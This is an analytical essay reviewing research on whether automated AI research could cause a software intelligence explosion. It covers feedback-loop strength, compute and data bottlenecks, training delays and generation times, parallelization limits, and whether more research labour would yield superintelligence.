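Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability. People were the first animals intelligent enough to do science, but they may be far from the most intelligent beings possible. Developers will probably train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood. If so, training could become much more efficient.

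This is a good argument that software can improve a long way, but it doesn't show that r will stay above 1 throughout. Progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit, just as human population growth slowed while there was still land to farm. Past estimates of r describe software that human researchers were improving, and they have already made the easiest improvements. Forethought reasonably concludes that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, because r will have had less time to fall.

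### Acceleration before full automation

Self-sustaining acceleration could begin while people still do some of the research. To find out when, Cunningham and colleagues trace how one improvement contributes to the next. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, which adds to research effort, which leads to better algorithms.

They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes a model 2% more capable, for example, the elasticity of that link is 2. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

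loop strength = (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (return to research effort)

If the result is above 1, a 1% improvement leads in the long run to a further improvement of more than 1%. Progress then keeps accelerating even if the company adds no people or chips. Under full automation, research effort would rise in proportion to software quality, so the first two terms would multiply to 1 and the condition would again be r above 1. Before full automation, AI adds less to research effort, so the loop is weaker.

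Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop is now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and assumed that the return to research effort is 1. On that assumption, the loop sustains itself only if research effort doubles each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, or rises by about 15% per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

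To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in their output. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop had a little under 60% of the strength it needed.

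The real figure may well be lower. The fourfold increase came from a staff survey and is probably too high. It also describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. By Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb for how much labour counts, a fourfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.1 times more productive, which is less than 5% per point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point has been growing. Early improvements may have added little because the models still couldn't finish useful tasks by themselves. If the whole fourfold increase had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

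The threshold depends on the return to research effort. If the return were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, research would need to become only about 8% more productive per point, and even the average gain of 9% would be enough. Their estimate counts only labour, so using it here gives a generously low threshold, but it shows that a higher return could overturn the finding that AI is below the threshold.

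Cunningham and Whitfill say much the same in a note for METR, where they describe the calculation as a very loose first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, agreed that AI hadn't yet reached the threshold for an explosion but thought that newer systems were probably getting close.

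METR's later finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace for a while, especially when the company is also adding staff and chips. Even crossing the threshold might start only one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, rather than a lasting explosion.

Better estimates would require information that only AI companies have, such as how much they spend on running AI systems to do research compared with paying people and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for this split, though it seems to be changing very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the threefold yearly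 increase used in the calculation. If algorithms haven't improved correspondingly faster, the return to research effort is below 1.

Companies could also measure the least certain link by randomly assigning some researchers a new model and others the old one, then comparing their progress. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 was a small experiment of this kind, but it covered only one task. To find out whether each new model adds more to researchers' progress than the last, a company would need to repeat the experiment across ordinary research and several generations of models.

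## Whether limited computing power and data would stop the feedback loop

The claim's fourth premise is that limits on computing power, data and time do not stop the feedback loop. Computing power is a serious problem for this premise because researchers have to test most of their ideas by training models. The growth model, however, assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, even if they share the same chips.

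Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and 200,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. If AI gave it the equivalent of 20 million researchers, each would have a hundredth of a chip. They could think much longer about every experiment, but most would be waiting for chips.

Companies have few spare chips for additional AI research because human researchers already use most of the research hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

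### How far labour can replace computing power

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort, F, as a combination of experiment compute, K, and labour, L:

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, now between compute and labour instead of between research tasks. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and the company starts with one unit of each, so F is 1. The table shows what F becomes if the company adds labour but no compute.

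| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

Labour might replace compute if researchers chose better experiments or designed more informative ones. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is above 1, they can do this well enough that progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, even with a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, limited compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

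Research could still speed up a lot before reaching a ceiling. If σ is 0.8, research effort could increase as much as sixteenfold, which might compress many years of progress into a few.

### Opposite answers from the same data

The two economists estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will give each researcher about 1.4 times as much compute when σ is 0.5, but four times as much when σ is 2. In symbols, with w for wages and p for the price of compute:

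ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

The study used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. It took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. The estimated σ was 2.58, which would mean labour can easily replace compute.

They then tried a second version of the model. As companies train larger models, they may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This version therefore replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models:

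E = x × (experiment compute / training compute)

The multiplier x accounts for researchers' ability to extrapolate from smaller experiments. If they could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of full size as from a full-size one, x would be 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of labour can make up for a shortage of large experiments.

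The answers differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the biggest training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If one counts compute, they bought far more of it as it got cheaper, which suggests they were willing to use it in place of labour. But they also kept paying for large experiments as these got more expensive, so counting experiments instead suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

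Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimated split for the same company and year that implies nine times as much compute went to experiments as to training, although the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed.

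The assumption that experiment compute is always a third of training compute especially weakens the second estimate. It means the number of large experiments never changes, so the data can't show how companies cope with having more or fewer of them. The first estimate uses better data, but it counts raw compute. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

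### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Whether limited computing power would stop the feedback loop depends mainly on whether useful experiments must grow as the largest training runs do. If experiments of a fixed size remain informative, better software reduces the computing power each one needs, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.

If experiments have to keep up with the biggest models, better software doesn't help in this way. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of any given ability. A company can now run last year's experiments with half the compute. But it can also use the algorithm to train a more capable model on all its chips, and the experiments needed to improve that model take as many chips as the old ones did. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible in this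 case, but they think it's unclear whether experiments have to keep up with the biggest models.

In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, a compute limit multiplies the exponent on labour, λ, by labour's share of research. Economists often estimate that share from spending, because a sensible company spends most on the inputs that contribute most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing models. Ho and Whitfill, whose figures gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the earlier example, also illustrate the effect of compute by cutting the returns to about a third.

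| Labour's share of research | λ after the correction | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (no compute limit) | 1.40 | 1.4 | 0.76 times |
| 55% (Greenblatt's rule of thumb) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.18 times |
| One third | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1.45 times |

If labour accounts for one third of research, progress slows down instead of speeding up. If the first doubling of software quality took 4.5 months, the next would take 6.5 months and the one after that 9.5. Nine doublings would take almost 23 years, compared with 17 months in the original example. Labour would have to account for at least 72% of research to keep r above 1 after the correction.

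This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that σ is 1, that the company never adds a chip, and that the split of spending between labour and chips when people did the research is a good guide to how much each would matter after AI took over. It also starts at today's pace of research, although automation could cause a large jump at the beginning. With a labour share of one third, a workforce a thousand times larger would do ten times as much research on the same chips, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10.

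If the pace of progress also rose tenfold at the start, the first doubling would take about two weeks. Software would double six times in a little over eight months, becoming 64 times better, before progress slowed to roughly its old pace. The same gain would take 27 months at today's pace. A compute limit strong enough to prevent an explosion could therefore still allow more than two years of software progress in less than a year.

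### Three ways around a shortage of chips

Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, as they already do with scaling laws, equations that predict how a model's loss will fall as training grows. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better extrapolation raises x. A single improvement in x wouldn't remove the limit, but the limit would keep receding if each generation of AI could extrapolate further than the last. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better methods, but warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger sizes.

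Experiments could also become cheaper as software improves, though this helps only if they don't have to grow with the biggest models.

With limited computing power, AI could still speed up research that needs few large experiments. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. An agent can test a faster piece of code in minutes without training a large model. But each of these gains may be small, and they may run out.

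METR tested how quickly the gains from extra AI labour run out by asking agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing per run. People's improvements cost more at first, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer models may do better. Still, experiments on a small model need little computing power, so the result suggests that extra AI labour can stop helping even when chips aren't scarce.

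### Evidence that past progress depended on scale

The best evidence against relying on small experiments comes from the history of language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its statistical analysis of published models suggested that very little of this gain came from algorithms that work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main inventions directly and reached the opposite conclusion.

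Researchers trained small transformers with and without each of several inventions and measured how much extra compute the worse version needed to reach the same loss. Most inventions saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they didn't test still gave less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

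Larger models made the difference between the two designs much bigger:

| Where the researchers compared them | Efficiency of the transformer relative to the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small models, higher loss | 7.9 times |
| Small models, lower loss | 29 times |
| Typical training runs of 2017 (extrapolated) | About 77 times |
| Typical training runs of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times |

The last figure is for an early version of the transformer, without later refinements. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data also saved more at larger scales, and by 2023 it had cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

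If future progress is similar, researchers who can run only small experiments may overlook the best ideas. The transformer's advantage would have looked modest in a small test, and some useful inventions might make a small model worse. A shortage of chips could therefore keep people or AI systems from discovering an algorithm as well as from benefiting from it.

Scale also affects how fast algorithms seem to improve. If developers kept one modern design and only made the models larger, the models would appear to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an older design, the LSTM, but would show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. Estimates of r that use an old design as the baseline may therefore count gains from extra chips as gains from research.

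The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so the figures for 2023 depend on extending a trend far beyond the models tested. The history also stops in 2023, before companies widely used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the trends by 25% in either direction. I have more confidence in the finding that some major inventions depend on scale than in the exact 88% or in the earlier statistical result, which didn't come from controlled experiments.

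Algorithmic progress may depend on scale partly because researchers were looking for algorithms that worked best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies had good reason to do this, since they were rapidly adding compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody has tested how much progress this would allow.

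Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale makes estimates of r too high but expects the error to be small. Companies probably compare their new algorithms with ones only months old, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In Davidson's made-up example, a company's algorithms appear to become about 3.3 times more efficient in a year, but only 2.5 times more efficient if it tests both the old and new algorithms at the older, smaller scale. That would reduce r by about a quarter, for example from 1.4 to about 1.1. Even a fairly small correction could matter when r is this close to 1.

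Recent experience at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated how many it used. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

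Both statements can be true, because a company can make rapid progress without much larger final training runs and still need many chips to find the algorithms. Kaplan's account weakens the argument that models can improve only if training runs keep growing quickly. It also makes the second of Whitfill and Wu's models less worrying, since experiments don't have to grow if the biggest runs don't. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have found the same algorithms with a fixed supply of chips.

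Some people who want to slow AI development are counting on limits to computing power to slow progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They also estimate that even a severe shortage of computing power for experiments would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

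Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving some teams extra compute and others extra AI labour, then comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, which should replace some of the guesses in current estimates.

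### What AI can learn without more human data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Worked examples from experts may also become less useful, since people would struggle to show how to do something better than any person can.

Much of mathematics and coding can be checked automatically, which avoids both problems. But testing whether a proposed drug works may take months of laboratory work and trials in patients. Other tasks depend on human judgement, which is slow to collect and often inconsistent. AI could therefore keep improving quickly in some fields while a shortage of data holds it back in others.

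AI research is well suited to producing new training data because it happens mostly on computers and much of it has a clear measure of success. An agent can change some training code and measure whether it runs faster, or train a small model and measure its loss on text it hasn't seen. AI companies also have detailed records of how their researchers work. A lack of human-written text alone is therefore unlikely to stop the loop.

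Automatic checks can't show which research questions are worth pursuing, and some take a lot of computing power. If the only way to find out whether a design works at full size is to train a full-size model, AI can produce more of this data only by using more chips, so limited computing power also limits the data.

Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better-filtered internet text and better practice problems. Filtering seems to give a one-time gain, but AI may be able to keep producing practice problems and could help design better ones. Others argue that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, in which case models would learn more from a fixed supply each year.

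### How AI could expand the supply of chips

The world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, which raises research output even without extra labour.

The two hardware loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to build more of them, could make the supply of computing power grow faster. AI also earns money that companies can spend on more hardware. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these loops add to that of the software loop. If the software loop had only 60% of the strength it needed to sustain itself, the chip and revenue loops could provide the other 40%.

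Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied software and hardware research together in 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the four found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. The result gives the conditions for an explosion in a mathematical model and doesn't establish that the real economy meets them.

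Expanding the hardware would be much slower than improving the software, and local opposition can stop construction altogether. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. If a shortage of compute held back software progress within months of full automation, better chips might revive it, but most would arrive years later.

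## How delays in training and testing limit the speed

The fourth premise also includes the claim that a lack of time does not stop the feedback loop. Even with plenty of chips and data, a company has to train a new model, test it and put it to work before the model can help build the next one. The growth model leaves out the delay from these steps, and Ord shows that including it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

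### Three kinds of growth

Let A again be the quality of AI software. In exponential growth, A rises in proportion to its own size:

dA/dt = kA

An animal population with steady birth and death rates grows like this. If it doubles in one year, it doubles again in the next.

Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Some growth of this kind heads towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve would become infinitely high. An example, with A starting at 1 and time in years, is:

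dA/dt = A²/4

The doublings take two years, then one, then six months, as in Yudkowsky's version of Solomonoff's argument, so the asymptote is four years away.

When AI does all the research, the growth model becomes:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, and λ and β are the same exponents as before. If the exponent of A is above 1, A rises towards a vertical asymptote. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Ord uses r for this exponent, whereas Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, but their values differ. With λ at 0.70 and β at 0.505, for example, the ratio is about 1.4 and the exponent about 1.2.

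In this model, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to an asymptote. Ord points out that this comes from the form of the equation, and gives a counterexample:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

The percentage growth rate is now log(A), which rises without limit, so growth is faster than exponential. But with natural logarithms and time in years, A always takes about eight months to reach the square of its current value. Starting from 10, it reaches 100 after eight months, 10,000 after 17 months and 100 million after 25 months. Because each squaring takes the same time, A remains finite at every future date.

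AI research might follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, perhaps by learning from the others' work. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, because a little duplicated work or extra difficulty would slow growth to something less extreme. Once the model includes delays, however, growth is normally faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

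### Why an asymptote needs ever shorter generations

Generation time is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, such as a week, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains become.

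Reaching an asymptote would require infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation time would have to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough to keep the total time finite. If the first generation took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit. If each generation took three quarters as long as the one before, the total would be finite.

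The table assumes that capability doubles with each generation and that the first generation takes three months. In the last column, each generation takes 25% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

| Generations completed | Capability compared with the start | Months taken if every generation takes three months | Months taken if each is a quarter shorter | Months taken if each is a quarter shorter, with a one-month minimum |
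|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 times | 6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 16 times | 12 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 256 times | 24 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 60 | 11.96 | 24.2 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 12 | Never |

Only the fourth column has an asymptote, at 12 months. To reach it, the company would have to train, test and start using its 20th new model in about nine hours, and later ones in minutes and then seconds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero.

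Doubling time can't replace generation time in this argument. If capability squared every three months, its doubling time would fall towards zero, but there would still be no asymptote. Similarly, if an AI system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but that alone wouldn't show that an asymptote lay ahead.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for the growth model that Chan and colleagues use. They added a fixed delay between an improvement in software and the larger AI workforce it makes possible. With any delay, however short, the model never reaches infinity, even if r is very high. Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, the number of doublings completed eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so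 software that had become 1,000 times better would be about a million times better 6.4 months later. The proof doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements help researchers immediately.

Even a real asymptote in a measure of AI progress might not reflect unlimited ability. Ord gives the example of measuring AI by the average time between its mistakes. If a system stopped making mistakes on some set of tasks, this measure would become infinite, but the system would only have become 100% reliable on those tasks. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness.

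### What sets the generation time

Training is probably the longest step, and the biggest runs take three months or more. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training runs for leading language models had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020.

The company then has to find out whether the new model is better and whether it is safe to use. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that these checks may become more demanding as systems improve. Testing a model on exam questions takes minutes, but finding out whether it can manage a long research project may mean letting it attempt one.

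Companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, so public release dates are a poor guide to how long each generation takes. Safety tests before a public release slow the loop only if the company also waits for them before using the model internally. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside evaluation before internal use, which could make each generation take longer.

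Some loops are much faster than others. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and better scaffolding takes seconds. Scaffolding is the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, and an agent could rewrite its own many times a day. But Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

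### Ways to shorten training

A company chooses how long its training runs last, and faster progress would give it a reason to choose shorter ones. A run that has to finish by a certain date can start early and use more computing time, or start late and use better algorithms and chips. If g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic and chip efficiency, the amount of useful training in a run of length L is proportional to:

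L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the combined exponential rate at which algorithms and chips improve. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. These figures give a best length of about 8.6 months, which Epoch AI expected the longest runs to reach around 2027. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about a month.

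Better algorithms also make shorter runs more productive. In an example from Forethought, training becomes 30 times more efficient. A company could use a factor of 3 of that gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more capable.

Tom Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much retraining would slow an explosion. Suppose that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. To make the cycle twice as fast, an AI company also has to halve its training time, which uses up the gain from one more doubling. The pace then doubles every six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

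That calculation assumes training runs get shorter gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long. Software initially doubles every two to six weeks, depending on the case. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity. These figures are useful for comparing the cases but aren't forecasts.

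| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings, which is between the second and third rows. Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in these cases but doesn't prevent it. The model can reach infinity because it assumes that training continuously incorporates better algorithms, with no minimum delay. It also assumes that a company can shorten training by spreading it over enough chips. If training contains many steps that must happen in order, the delay could be much longer.

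A company can avoid some retraining by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. Davidson left these improvements out of the calculation and thinks they might allow a much faster explosion. Reinforcement learning has already produced large gains, but it also takes time, because each score on a day-long task arrives only after a day. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either more efficient training or post-training improvements can go.

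### How many researchers can work at once

Adding AI researchers may not shorten other steps, such as testing, by much. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. It couldn't do this in ten minutes even if it hired every engineer alive, because people would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Two teams doing the same research also produce little more than one, since a second copy of an idea adds almost nothing.

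The standard growth model uses λ to account for duplicated work, but it sets no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times as many make it 100 times as fast. Trammell thinks that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. If that limit were 100 times the present number, any researchers beyond it would add nothing until someone found a better way to divide the work. Trammell calls the tools and methods that raise the limit "parallelization technology". An example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

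The result depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research labour, the standard model still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

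AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without any training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

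OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project shows that about 10,000 agents can work on one problem at once, but not whether they were faster than 1,000 would have been. A mathematical proof also doesn't require months of model training. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show at what group size extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination raises that limit.

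Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion and doesn't claim that these limits will necessarily delay such an explosion in AI. Adding researchers is only one way to speed up research. Smarter AI could choose better experiments and so need fewer rounds, and faster chips could shorten each round.

### How much progress the delays still allow

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, AI takes over more of the research and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes a very fast exponential. Capability then levels off as the software approaches some limit. The last column of the first table shows the first two phases. After the fourth generation, capability doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, compared with 16-fold if every generation takes three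 months.

In the scenario with the strongest feedback in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, AI goes from broadly competent to far more capable in about five months, even though improvements take half a year to affect later research. The same change takes 72 years if AI gives no help with research. The five-month transition can be shorter than a single delay because the effects of many earlier improvements are still arriving. The strength of the feedback is an assumption, not an estimate, so the result shows only that a long delay doesn't rule out a fast transition.

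The claim is only that superintelligence would arrive within a few years, which doesn't require progress to approach infinite speed. Two years is long enough for eight generations of AI at three months each, or almost 20 if the time per generation shrinks to a month. Whether that is enough depends on how much each generation improves on the last. Even if AI made progress ten times faster with no further acceleration, ten years of progress would take one year. A jump to superintelligence within days is much harder to defend, because it would require very large gains without a long training run.

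Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A steady fall would suggest that training delays were becoming less of a limit. If generation times stopped falling while AI did more and more of the research, that would be evidence the loop was approaching its minimum duration.

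## Whether faster AI research would produce superintelligence

The claim's fifth premise is that the feedback loop continues until AI reaches superintelligence. The growth models mostly assume this, because they measure the efficiency of AI software or the amount of research labour it supplies, neither of which is intelligence. In the example where software quality doubled nine times in 17 months, a company could end up with 512 times as many AI researchers, each no better than the ones it started with.

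Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says researchers have yet to model an explosion in intelligence itself. He regards the existing models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine that with expanding the workforce. This seems right for the amount of research done, but the models don't set a lower bound on intelligence, because the workforce could keep growing even if research stopped producing more capable systems.

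How much this matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a demanding standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do this on virtually every kind of task, perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so they can't build a superintelligence of their own. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it is superhuman only at Go.

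### A million physicists and one Einstein

A labour explosion would produce the equivalent of a million competent physicists in 1905, rather than an Albert Einstein. Each of the million could follow any published argument and do any calculation correctly, but would be very unlikely to come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Suppose each of them has a chance p of having the key idea in a given year, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them has it is:

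1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000

If p is one in a million, the chance is 63%. If p is one in 100 million, the chance is 1%. But physicists who thought 100 times faster would do a century of thinking in that year, which would bring the chance back to 63%. If p is zero, adding more physicists or making them think faster wouldn't help. Copies of one AI model would probably do worse than the formula suggests, because their ideas wouldn't be independent.

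Someone also has to recognize the right idea among a huge number of wrong ones. General relativity explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, so physicists who could never have invented the theory could still see that it worked. Without a check like that, the million would need judgement closer to Einstein's to choose between their proposals.

So enough ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one in some cases but not all. They can do it when the idea has a real chance of occurring to one of them and a good idea is easy to recognise. They would also outperform Einstein at most of physics, since no single person can do a million calculations at once or keep up with every specialism.

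### Whether speed and numbers are enough

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each thinking far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. The systems would share knowledge more easily than people do. They would also need fewer layers of management, because an AI chief executive could, fairly literally, talk to every employee.

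Fifty thousand experts working for ten years do 500,000 years of work. The 20 million researcher-equivalents that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's hardware could do the same amount in about nine days, or in three months if the estimate is ten times too high. Years of work aren't the same as results, but the margin is so large that the AI workforce could waste most of its effort and still accomplish more than the experts on any problem that can be divided into parts.

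The number of running AI systems could grow without a feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper chips, higher investment and better algorithms have together been raising effective computing power about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 is 11.25, which they round down). Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. For each AI system now in use, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people on Earth.

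Whether so many copies would work well together is less clear. Human organisations gain partly from dividing up the work and partly from having members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much copies of one model, given different instructions, can gain in the second way.

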